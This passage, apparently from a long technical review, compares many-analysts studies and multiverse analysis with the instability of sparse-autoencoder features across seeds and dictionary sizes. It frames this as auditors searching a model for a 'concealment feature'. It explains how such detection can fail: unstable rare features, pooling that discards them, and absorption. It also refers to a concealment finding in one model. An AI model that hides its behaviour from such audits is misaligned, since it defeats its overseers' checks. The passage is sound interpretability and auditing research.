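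The immigration study drew similar criticism. Engzell objected that its teams were testing several hypotheses at once, which is again an objection to the question. In 2023 Auspurg and Brüderl added that the organisers had not followed the standards of meta-analysis, which include giving noisy estimates less weight so that a team with a very imprecise method does not make the whole field look divided. Huntington-Klein and Portner took up this suggestion in their own study and found that weighting reduced the spread of estimates by 7% to 16%. This suggests that the criticism is fair but that weighting makes little difference to the spread, at least for their data. Huntington-Klein and Portner also cite work by Borjas and Breznau (2024) as evidence that researchers' political views affect their findings, although Breznau and colleagues had found that researcher characteristics explained very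 little.

### Running every specification

A multiverse analysis examines how a result depends on the decisions made in turning raw data into a dataset. Steegen (2016) observes that these decisions, such as where to split a scale into categories, are often arbitrary and rarely justified, so one raw file yields many reasonable datasets, which together form the multiverse. The main example, which Heterodox Academy retells, is a study of how women's fertility relates to their religious and political attitudes. Steegen systematically varied the processing decisions in that study to see how they affected the result.

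FORRT's open-science glossary entry *Multiverse analysis* distinguishes a data multiverse, which varies the data processing, from a model multiverse, which varies the statistical model. Auspurg and Brüderl mostly built a model multiverse. If there are too many combinations to run, an analyst can run a sample of them. *Multicurious*, a 2026 guide to the method, includes this option in its definition. Interpretability researchers would often need to sample, because each new specification may mean training another autoencoder.

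In 2020, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson proposed a similar method, the specification curve. The analyst again runs many defensible specifications, but plots the estimates as a curve from smallest to largest, with marks below each point showing which choices produced it. If all the low estimates in the football data came from models that adjust for club, the marks under the left end of the curve would show this. FORRT distinguishes the two methods by their display, since a multiverse analysis usually comes with a histogram and a tile plot. Simonsohn and colleagues also proposed a test of the whole curve. The analyst removes the effect from the data, for instance by shuffling, reruns every specification, and repeats this many times to see how often chance alone produces a curve as strong as the real one.

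Both methods cover only the options the analyst has thought of, and they count every combination equally, even one that no working researcher would choose. Asking many teams brings in options the organisers never considered, though the teams mostly choose the customary ones. It also brings in the teams' mistakes and their own readings of the question. If a multiverse analysis produces a much narrower range of results than the teams do, the extra spread must come from those mistakes and readings, or from options the analyst left out.

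A multiverse analysis shows the effect of each analytic choice. Breznau and colleagues struggled to isolate these effects from the records of 73 teams because few teams made the same combination of choices. In the football multiverse, the estimates formed two clusters, at odds ratios of about 1.2 and 1.3, and adjusting for club lowered the average estimate by 0.12.

A multiverse is only as good as the list of options. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler’s Guide to the Multiverse*, worry that researchers have been calling alternatives "arbitrary" or equally "reasonable" with little guidance on how to judge that. They divide decisions into three types, and the football data can supply an example of each:

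- Type E, where there is a principled reason to think the options equivalent. Two raters scored each player's skin tone and agreed closely, so an analyst could reasonably use either rater's scores.
- Type N, where there is a principled reason to think they are not. A player who gets a red card misses the rest of that match and at least the next one, so he has less time to score. Red cards therefore affect goals, and adjusting for goals distorts the estimate.
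- Type U, where nobody knows. Clubs may teach an aggressive style, which is a reason to adjust for club. Top clubs may also discriminate when they sign players and prefer those who avoid red cards, which is a reason not to.

In a full multiverse, one two-way decision with an unsound option makes half of all the specifications unsound, however many good decisions are also included. The spread in results then looks like uncertainty about the world, though it comes from a mistake in the list of options. For Type U decisions, Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend running the multiverse as a deliberately exploratory analysis. The share of specifications that support a claim is not the probability that the claim is true.

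### Standardising one stage at a time

A more direct way to find the source of a disagreement is to take choices away from the same teams and see how much the spread in their results shrinks. Huntington-Klein and Portner did this with 146 teams of researchers in applied microeconomics. The teams studied DACA, an American programme that since 2012 has allowed some undocumented immigrants who arrived as children to work legally. Each team used the same national survey to estimate three times how much eligibility changed the probability of working full-time.

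In the first task, the teams chose nearly everything. In the second, the organisers specified the research design, with exact definitions of the eligible group and the comparison group. In the third, they kept that design and also supplied a cleaned dataset. An earlier and much smaller study, Huntington-Klein (2021), had found that the seven researchers who replicated each of two published results prepared the data very differently, so cleaning was an obvious possible cause of differences between the teams' results.

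The table leaves out one team that misunderstood the task. The interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the estimates, from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

| | Few limits | Shared design | Shared design and cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interquartile range, weighted (percentage points) | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Interquartile range, unweighted | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Median estimate | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
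| Median standard error | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Share of teams with a significant effect | 78% | 60% | 64% |

The spread fell by about a quarter from the first task to the last, but the change in variance was not statistically significant, so the drop is uncertain. Most of the disagreement in the middle of the distribution remained when every team had the same design and the same cleaned data.

The shared design widened the spread of results because many teams did not follow it. Huntington-Klein and Portner report that 20–25% of teams exactly matched the definition of the eligible group, although their breakdown by field adds up to 47 of 145, or 32%. Teams that matched it tended to report larger effects, like those of the third task, while the others reported effects close to those of the first. The organisers also mistakenly left the education requirement out of the instructions for the first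 task, so the question changed slightly between the first task and the second.

In the teams' code, a mistake can look much like a defensible choice. Eligible people had to have finished high school or served in the military, but a few teams selected people who had not served, probably because they misread the survey's code for "veteran". Eligible people also had to have lived in the country since 15 June 2007. Many teams used only the year of arrival, which doesn't show whether someone who came in 2007 met that deadline. In the second task, 58 teams counted such people as eligible and 44 did not. The organisers could have ended this disagreement by announcing a rule, but the rule would still have misclassified some people.

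Teams' estimates in one task were also only weakly correlated with their estimates in the next (below 0.2). If the spread had come mainly from settled schools of thought, we would expect the same teams to give high or low estimates each time.

The spread in the third task is perhaps the closest measure of structural disagreement, but it also includes errors. Some estimates in that task implied, implausibly, that eligibility had cut full-time work by 81 percentage points or raised it by 65. The organisers mostly relied on what teams wrote in a survey and did not check the reported results against the code. The smaller sample in the later tasks also makes two sensible models more likely to differ by chance.

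Researchers agreed most where their profession already had a convention. They used linear regression in 82% of the submissions. They had no shared convention for choosing control variables, and 435 submissions contained 333 different sets. On this basis, Huntington-Klein and Portner recommend standards for data cleaning, but they warn that an untested standard could lead everyone to the same wrong answer.

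*Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld and Dreber, 2024) reports a study in which 164 teams of finance researchers tested six hypotheses on 720 million trades in a European stock-index future. The organisers gave the teams feedback instead of imposing restrictions. They defined the "nonstandard error" as the interquartile range of the teams' estimates, so it measures how much estimates vary between researchers with the same sample, whereas a standard error measures how much an estimate would vary between samples. For the yearly change in market efficiency, the median estimate was −1.1% and the nonstandard error was 6.7 percentage points, compared with about 3.4 for ordinary sampling error on the same scale.

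Part of this disagreement again came from the vagueness of the question. "Market efficiency" means roughly that prices move like a random walk, and some teams tested this by comparing price movements over seconds with those over minutes, while others compared days with months. Teams that used short intervals tended to find that efficiency fell, and some that used long ones found that it rose. The question about clients' share of trading volume leaves much less to interpretation, and its nonstandard error was 1.2 points.

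Carelessness probably contributed too. The spread of estimates was 25% smaller when a team's code was one standard deviation easier to reproduce, and 33% smaller when peer evaluators rated its work one standard deviation higher. These are correlations, so they do not show that better checking would have narrowed the spread.

After the first results, the teams went through three rounds of feedback and revision. They read comments from two evaluators, then saw the five best-rated papers, and finally submitted whatever estimate they now believed, without having to supply code. The nonstandard error fell by 47% in total. Comments may have led teams to correct mistakes, but teams may also have moved towards the top-rated papers out of deference, and that part of the convergence works like a convention. Huntington-Klein and Portner found no effect of peer review on the spread, but their reviewers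 worked in pairs, revision was optional, and most researchers did not revise.

### How the flip rate depends on the categories

These experiments measure the spread of estimates, but a reader who needs a yes-or-no answer will care more about the flip rate F and the modal share.

Suppose ten teams look for a concealment feature. Six say yes, three say no, and one calls its result inconclusive. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of teams. The two teams agree in 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36 of these pairs and disagree in the other 54, so F = 54/90 = 0.60. The modal share, 6/10, also happens to be 0.60.

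Both numbers depend on how finely someone sorts the conclusions, so they can change even when no team changes its mind. If an organiser counts "inconclusive" as "no", because that team did not find concealment either, the split is six to four. F drops to 0.53 and the modal share stays at 0.60. If she counts it as "yes", because the team did not rule concealment out, the split is seven to three, F is 0.47 and the modal share is 0.70. If she keeps "inconclusive" separate but divides the six yes answers into three "strong" and three "weak", F rises to 0.80 and the modal share falls to 0.30.

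Merging two categories that hold a and b of the N teams lowers F by 2ab / [N(N − 1)], while the modal share rises or stays the same. Using a single category puts every team in agreement, and treating every distinct estimate as its own conclusion usually gives an F close to 1. The organisers should therefore choose categories that suit the decision that depends on the result, and fix them before seeing the answers.

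The spread of estimates can also shrink while the flip rate, F, stays the same. F was 0.44 for the football teams. Auspurg and Brüderl used a sharper question, and the estimates from their 486 models had a far smaller spread. But those estimates clustered near the significance threshold, and 68% of them were significant, so F was again 0.44.

The same thing happened with the economists. If results are classed only as "significant" or "not significant", F was about 0.35 in the first task, 0.48 in the second and 0.46 in the third. By the last task, the middle half of the estimates had moved closer together, yet two teams drawn at random were more likely to contradict each other than at the start. The shared design restricted the teams to smaller samples, so their standard errors more than doubled and more of the estimates fell close to the significance threshold.

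## Random seeds in sparse autoencoders

Of the ten choices on which team A and team B could have differed, the seed is the one nobody would dispute, because there is no reason to prefer one seed to another. Del Giudice and Gangestad call this a Type E decision. If two seeds lead to different findings, an unsound choice of seed can't be the explanation. Researchers can also isolate the seed's effect by training the same autoencoder twice on the same activations with different seeds and comparing the features.

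### Matching features from two runs

Researchers first have to pair up the features, which have no natural order. Feature 512 in one run has nothing to do with feature 512 in the next, and shuffling an autoencoder's features leaves its output unchanged. Researchers therefore compare directions, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The value is 1 when a and b point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers can compare the features' decoder directions, the encoder weights that determine when each feature is active, or both.

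Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature from one run with the most similar feature in the other, even if several features share a partner. One-to-one matching uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest average similarity, using each feature only once. Both methods give every feature a partner, however poor the match, so researchers also need a cut-off for calling two features the same. Many use a cosine similarity of 0.7, which is an angle of about 45 degrees.

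A match above 0.7 is unlikely to occur by chance in these spaces. Two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035, as Jedryszek and Crook (2026) note in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, randomly rotated one dictionary and found that no feature then had a match above 0.7. In the unrotated dictionaries, matched features were active on the same tokens (median correlation 0.90), while a feature and its second-best match were not (0.03 or less).

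Matched features also tend to have similar labels. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, asked a language model to rate how similar two labels were in meaning. The ratings averaged 8.3 out of 10 for pairs of features with a cosine above 0.58, and 1.7 for the worst-matched pairs. A match at 0.7 therefore usually means that two runs have learned features that respond to the same thing. Lim and colleagues point out that this does not show whether the two features have the same effect on the model.

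The share of features that match across seeds can still depend heavily on the matching rule. Jedryszek and Crook trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits with three seeds. In one setting, 48% of features had a decoder similarity above 0.7 with a feature in another run. In the same autoencoders, 1.7% met a stricter rule, which required one-to-one matching to give the same partner for encoder and decoder, with both similarities above 0.7.

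### How many features two runs share

Early results suggested that autoencoders trained with different seeds could learn similar features. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Those trained in the standard way, to rebuild the model's activations, learned similar features under two seeds. Those trained only to preserve the model's final output did not, which suggests that many different sets of features can lead to the same output. When training also penalised changes to the activations in later layers, the features were again similar across seeds.

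Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less overlap between TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k largest entries. They used the strict rule, which requires one-to-one matching and a cosine of at least 0.7 on both encoder and decoder. Two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, for one layer of the small open model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features, although both were trained on the same text in the same order. On Llama 3 8B, a much larger model from Meta, two autoencoders with 131,000 features shared only 30%.

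They then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia, for a total of nine. About 35% of the features in any one run still had no match in the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in any other run, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight. Some features must therefore appear in nearly every run, and others in hardly any.

Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap fell as they added features to the dictionary or allowed more to be active at once, and rose with longer training. Lim and colleagues found that the number of active features had an especially sharp effect in an even smaller model, Pythia-70M. With 64 features active per token, 64% of features had a match in both of the other two runs. With 128 the figure was 56%, and with 256 it was 3%. Most features in the last case were never active, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

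The type of autoencoder also matters, though researchers disagree about how. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained with the λ penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia-160M, after tuning each type's settings to maximize its consistency. TopK had the highest average similarity, at about 0.80, while the standard type did worse because many of its features were rarely active. The 0.80 is an average cosine similarity between matched features, so it does not mean that 80% of features recurred.

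A feature can have a good label and still not appear in a run with a different seed. Paulo and Belrose had a language model label features, then tested how well each label predicted the passages in which its feature was active. One label, which described abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, scored 0.87 out of 1, compared with an average of 0.72. The feature matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and a label about characters embedded in longer words. An analyst with only the first autoencoder would have had no reason to doubt the Supreme Court feature, and one with only the second would not have known about it.

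Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up a model's activations, but that researchers should not treat its features as a complete list of the features the model truly uses.

### Reappearance across 96 runs

Comparing two runs shows how many features have a match, but gives little idea of how reliably any one of them returns. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. They took one run as the reference and looked for each of its features in the other 95, using nearest-neighbour matching on the decoder directions alone. A feature's reappearance probability is

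p̂ = (number of other runs with a match of at least 0.7) / 95

The average was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it came back in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it came back in at most 5%. By this measure, 52% of the features were stable and about 10% were unstable. More training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at around 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

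Next they tested how much the unstable features matter. They set randomly chosen features to zero, rebuilt the activations from the rest, and measured how much of the variation the reconstruction captured. They also put the reconstruction back into GPT-2 to see how much worse it predicted the next token. Unstable features are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so they removed four unstable features for every stable one. Even so, removing the unstable features did little harm by either measure, while removing the stable ones did considerably more.

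Many of the unstable features respond to spelling. Among those with reasonably accurate labels, 39% had a label containing the word "substring", compared with 11% of stable features. Typical labels describe words starting with "Div" or names starting with "Mc". Labels for stable features more often describe phrases or constructions, such as "no longer" and related negations.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable directions differ individually between runs but together occupy a similar part of the activation space. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable features account for another run's unstable features almost as well as the other run's own main directions do. A subspace can persist while the directions inside it change, much as two people can describe positions on the same tabletop using axes at different angles.

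They built an artificial example to show that this could explain the instability. It had 100 known features in 32 dimensions, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, but a learned feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The features in the plane are non-identifiable because training does not strongly favor one set of directions there over another.

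The researchers say that real unstable features may also have other causes. The shared region in GPT-2 is also much larger than a plane. Its effective dimension is roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, or about 60% to 65% of the full space, so knowing that a feature lies in it narrows down the feature's direction only a little.

### Why the percentages differ

The gap between Paulo and Belrose's 30% and the average of 0.75 doesn't show that the problem has shrunk, because the studies used different methods and models. The two numbers measure similar things, since averaging the reappearance probability over all features gives the average share that has a match in another run. But Paulo and Belrose required the encoder and decoder to agree, while Gerasimov and colleagues used only the decoder. Paulo and Belrose also studied different models, with much larger dictionaries, and recorded the output of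 a single component, whereas the GPT-2 study recorded the residual stream.

One-to-one matching is probably not the main reason for the gap. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their comparison with it and got nearly the same set of matched features, and Paulo and Belrose also found that it made little difference. The effects of the other differences between these two settings are hard to separate because no study has changed them one at a time.

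Results can vary widely even on a single model. Jedryszek and Crook trained ordinary TopK autoencoders on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, and fewer than 10% of their features had a decoder match above 0.7. Lim and colleagues used the same model and layer with similar sparsity, and 64% of their features matched under a rule that required a match in both other runs. Their dictionaries were half the size, which may have raised the figure. Training length could matter more. In their runs, among the features they could classify as stable or unstable, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion.

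The GPT-2 study changes how one should interpret the earlier result. A count of shared features weights every feature equally, so 30% overlap could mean that two autoencoders give very different accounts of the model, or that they agree on the most important features and differ on many minor ones. The masking tests support the second interpretation, at least on GPT-2. They provide less reassurance about a claim that depends on one named feature, like the concealment finding for Mythos Preview, because the average importance of unstable features is weak evidence about that particular feature.

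All these percentages may also overstate how well features would match between independent teams. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the training text and its order the same and changed only the starting weights. Lim and colleagues expect this to make features easier to match. Independent teams would probably use different text as well as different seeds.

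### Two auditors looking for one feature

Suppose a concealment feature appears in a run with probability p = 0.4, and two auditors each train one autoencoder independently. They disagree about whether the feature exists when one finds it and the other doesn't, which happens with probability

2p(1 − p) = 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48

This is the flip rate for that feature, and neither auditor has made a mistake. If the first auditor has reported finding the feature, disagreement is more likely, because the second auditor will fail to find it 60% of the time.

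If each auditor trains five autoencoders, how often they disagree depends on how many of the five must contain the feature before an auditor reports it. If one is enough, each auditor reports it with probability q = 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92, and they disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), or 14%. If a majority is required, q is 0.32 and they disagree 43% of the time, only slightly less often than with one autoencoder each.

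The table gives the chance of disagreement for this feature and two others, one with the average reappearance probability from the GPT-2 study and one at the upper limit for an unstable feature.

| Probability that a run contains the feature | One autoencoder each | Five each, one is enough | Five each, majority required | Five each, all required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 35% | under 1% | under 1% |
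| 0.40 | 48% | 14% | 43% | 2% |
| 0.75 | 38% | under 1% | 19% | 36% |

For the rarest feature, training more autoencoders makes disagreement more common if auditors count a feature as present when any one of their autoencoders finds it. With one autoencoder each, both auditors usually miss the feature and agree that it isn't there. With five, each auditor has a 23% chance of finding it, so often only one of them finds it. They would need about 50 autoencoders each to bring the rate of disagreement down to 14%.

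Low disagreement can also be misleading. If the auditors require all five autoencoders to contain a feature, and that feature has p = 0.4, they agree 98% of the time, almost always that it is absent. Reporting the count, such as "two of five", would be more informative. The count still gives only a rough estimate of p, since with five runs and p = 0.4 the standard error is 0.22.

### Rare features and safety

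Concealment is probably rare in ordinary text, so an auditor needs to know whether rare features are less stable. Song and colleagues have the most direct evidence. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M and grouped the matched features by how often they activated.

| Activations per million tokens | Number of features | Average cosine with match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
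| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

The rarest group averaged well below the usual cut-off of 0.7, but its standard deviation was 0.28, so some very rare features still had close matches.

They explain the pattern with artificial data in which some groups of concepts are more common than others. When the dictionary is too small to hold every concept, the number of features for group i is approximately proportional to pᵢ^1.4, where pᵢ is how often the group occurs. A group that occurs a tenth as often therefore gets about 1/25 as many features. These are too few to represent all of the group's concepts, and different runs may represent different ones.

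Other evidence suggests that frequency is less important. Paulo and Belrose found that the least frequently active features generally had no match, but that many unmatched features were active more often than features common to all the runs. Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single run whether a feature would be stable. Using frequency alone, the chance of scoring a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one was only 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

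These results may differ partly because Lim and colleagues excluded rare features. They left out any feature active fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million. Song and colleagues found the lowest similarity among features active fewer than 54 times per million. Frequency may therefore predict similarity mainly among very rare features.

Crowding, measured as a feature's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, was a better predictor. It gave 0.82 alone and 0.87 when combined with five other statistics. Crowded features were more stable than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. An auditor with only one autoencoder could use low crowding as an easily computed warning that a feature may be unstable, though nobody has tested this on the very rare features she may care about most.

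None of these studies tracked a feature for deception or concealment across seeds, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Such a feature would probably be less stable because it would be rare in web text. But it would also be more abstract than a spelling pattern, and the stable features in GPT-2 were more often abstract. Training the autoencoder on transcripts of agents at work might make the feature more common and so more stable. On balance, a rare safety feature is probably less stable than average, but an auditor would have to train several autoencoders to find out how much less.

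The masking tests can't settle its importance either, because they average over ordinary text, where a feature active on one token in a million can barely affect the average. The same feature could still matter a great deal in the few transcripts where the agent hides something.

### Training for stability

Some researchers have changed the training method so that different seeds give more similar features. The archetypal autoencoder, which Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) describe in *Archetypal SAE*, limits where the learned directions can point. Each direction has to be a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. Using hundreds of millions of activations for this would be impractical, so the researchers first group them into 32,000 clusters and use the cluster centres, C. The dictionary is then

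D = WC + Λ

where training adjusts the weights W and a small correction Λ, which lets the directions move slightly outside the range of the averages.

On the image model DINOv2, this method gave an average cosine of 0.93 between matched features from different runs, compared with 0.54 for TopK. It captured 89.3% of the variation, almost as much as TopK's 89.5%. Some of the agreement may come from how the directions are initialised. The published code starts them at the cluster centres, so runs that use the same centres begin with the same dictionary. But the features also seem to be better. When Fel and colleagues made collages of known objects, the archetypal features identified the objects present with about 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK.

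The method's drawbacks include an extra clustering step and, so far, a restriction to images. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text but could not get competitive reconstructions.

Jedryszek and Crook took a simpler approach and added a penalty on large weights. On Pythia-70M, the share of active features that met the strict matching rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, about 90% of the features stopped working, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in one autoencoder. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the improvement came from the smaller dictionary. The surviving features were also harder to label automatically. The method produced valid labels for only 185 of the 300 they sampled, compared with all 300 from the ordinary autoencoder.

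Another option is to train several autoencoders and combine them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from different runs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the resulting autoencoder reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one. It did slightly better on two standard benchmarks and slightly worse on two others. The further training made some of the selected features less stable again, which suggests that the less stable directions help with reconstruction.

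Pooling multiplies training compute by the number of runs, although a modest number of runs removed most of the unstable features. The selection rule is a bigger drawback for a safety auditor because it discards features that appear in few runs. Two teams that both use pooling could each discard a concealment feature and then agree that none exists.

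## Dictionary size in sparse autoencoders

Two teams could disagree because they chose different dictionary sizes, even if each trained enough autoencoders to average out the effect of the seed. Google DeepMind's open Gemma Scope collection, for example, offers autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 features for the same model layers. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained with different seeds have a smaller share of their features in common when their dictionaries are larger. Size also changes what the features respond to. In a larger dictionary, some broad features split into narrower ones, new features appear for things the smaller autoencoder missed, and some general features stop responding to cases they should cover.

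### How a broad feature splits

Feature splitting happens when several narrow features in a larger autoencoder replace one broad feature in a smaller one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example from 2023. A small autoencoder had one feature for base64 text, which encodes data as a string of characters, while a larger autoencoder had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII within such text.

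The training formula encourages splitting because it penalises active features but not the size of the dictionary. On a digit in base64 text, a small autoencoder might activate one feature for base64 and another for digits, and be penalised for both. A larger one can use a single feature for digits in base64 text and be penalised only for that one.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses sets to define the relationship between a broad feature and several narrow ones. The broad feature is active on roughly the same inputs as all the narrow features combined, and few inputs activate more than one narrow feature.

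Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) consider some splitting harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, they found one feature for tokens starting with a capital L and another for tokens starting with a lowercase l. They reason that an analyst can easily find both and may even prefer to have them separate. To detect splits, they train a classifier on the best single feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a feature raises the classifier's F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms) by more than 0.03, they count that feature as part of a split. Researchers still use this test, for example in *Tree SAE* (2026).

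### Moving features between autoencoders

Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to find which features of a larger autoencoder are new. An analyst copies a feature into a smaller autoencoder by adding its contribution to the reconstruction. If the error falls, the feature added information the smaller autoencoder lacked. A rise in error means the information was already there and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

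They applied this to eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they classed a feature as novel if its cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. For two autoencoders from Gemma Scope, they set the cut-off at 0.4. They chose both values after exploring the data, so the count of novel features also depends on an analyst's choice of cut-off.

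Going from 768 to 1,536 features produced 657 novel ones, or 43% of the larger dictionary. Differences between training runs probably explain few of these, because when two autoencoders were the same size, 94% of features had a match with a similarity above 0.7. One of the novel features responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of about 0.3. Where this feature was active, the smaller autoencoder's error rose by 0.59, twice the increase for the larger one.

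Adding the novel features to the smaller autoencoder cut its error by almost 10%. The larger autoencoder's error was 18% lower than the smaller one's original error, so new information accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest comes from representing the same information more finely. To reproduce that part, Leask and colleagues grouped similar features from the two dictionaries, then replaced the small autoencoder's features in each group with the large one's. By alternately adding novel features and swapping groups, they moved step by step from 768 features to 12,288, and both kinds of step reduced the error on average.

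### Breaking features into parts

In some of these groups, one feature in the larger dictionary was similar to several in the smaller one, which is the reverse of splitting. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small autoencoder might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and would use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger autoencoder can have nine features, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with a single feature. Training rewards the second arrangement even if the model itself handles colour and shape separately.

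To look for such combinations, they trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large one, instead of on the model's activations. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts resembled features from an ordinary autoencoder with 3,072 features.

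The parts capture only 55% of the variation in the feature directions, so they may leave out some of what makes up the Einstein feature. The parts may also depend on the size chosen for the meta-SAE.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a canonical set of features, meaning a unique and complete set whose features cannot be broken down further. The small dictionaries were incomplete, and many features in the large ones could be broken down. They recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task. They also tested how accurately a single feature could detect a property, such as the sentiment of a review, and found that the effect of dictionary size varied across eight datasets.

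### When a specific feature takes over

Chanin and colleagues found a less visible effect of size, which they named feature absorption. In an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, one feature appeared to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not activate on the token "short", even though the model can spell that word. A feature specific to "short" activated instead.

The training penalty explains why. Let s be a direction for "starts with S" and w a direction for the word "short", each of length 1 and at right angles. On the token "short", the activation to be rebuilt is s + w. An autoencoder can do this in two ways:

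- With separate features for s and w, each has an activation of 1, and the penalty is 2λ.
- With one merged feature pointing along (s + w)/√2, the activation is √2, and the penalty is about 1.41λ.

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the one with the merged feature uses fewer active features, so training favours it. The general feature must then be inactive on "short", because otherwise the reconstruction would include s twice. Merging works only in a hierarchy, where the specific concept never occurs without the general one. If "short" sometimes started with another letter, the merged feature would add s where it did not belong.

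Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial data with four known features. When the four occurred independently, an autoencoder with four features recovered them all. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the autoencoder's general feature stopped responding wherever the specific one was active. The autoencoder had as many features as there were to find, so a lack of space can't have been the cause. In a language model, a larger dictionary makes the problem worse because the dictionary has more room for specific features, such as one for the word "short".

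They also confirmed that the "short" feature carried the spelling information in place of the general feature. It pointed about a fifth as strongly in the "starts with S" direction as the general feature did, but was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Suppressing it changed the model's answer about the first letter far more than suppressing any other feature. After they removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, suppressing it no longer had a significant effect.

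To measure how common absorption is, they trained a probe for each letter and looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly while the main features for that letter were silent. They counted absorption if another feature pointed partly in the probe's direction and affected the model's answer much more than any other. The absorption rate is

number of absorptions / number of tokens the probe correctly identifies

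They found absorption in all of the several hundred autoencoders they tested, and more of it in those with larger dictionaries or fewer active features. Their measured rate is probably too low, because it misses cases where the general feature is weakly active or several specific features together absorb it. Their metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already moved the spelling information to another token. A later benchmark directly measures each feature's contribution to the probe. This gives more consistent results across layers, according to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025).

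An analyst is more likely to overlook absorption than splitting. The features produced by a split have labels that show they are narrow, but a general feature affected by absorption keeps its general label, and the passages where it is most active all fit that label. Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption matters most when someone relies on a feature to catch every instance of a behaviour such as deception.

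### Training several sizes at once

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to prevent absorption by changing the training objective. A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries, each inside the next. Theirs for Gemma 2 2B had 65,536 features, and training required the first 2,048 to reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on through five sizes. The main term in the formula adds up the errors:

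Σₘ ‖h − ĥₘ‖²

where ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features. If "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and "short" comes later, the general feature has to respond to "short", because the smallest dictionary can't use the specific feature.

With an average of 40 active features per token, the Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, a standard type. It needed one feature per first letter, while BatchTopK needed three. But it captured slightly less of the variation in the activations (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

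The difference also appeared in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary autoencoder with 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an ordinary autoencoder with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 features also had a "Lily" feature, but its general feature for female words still responded to "Lily".

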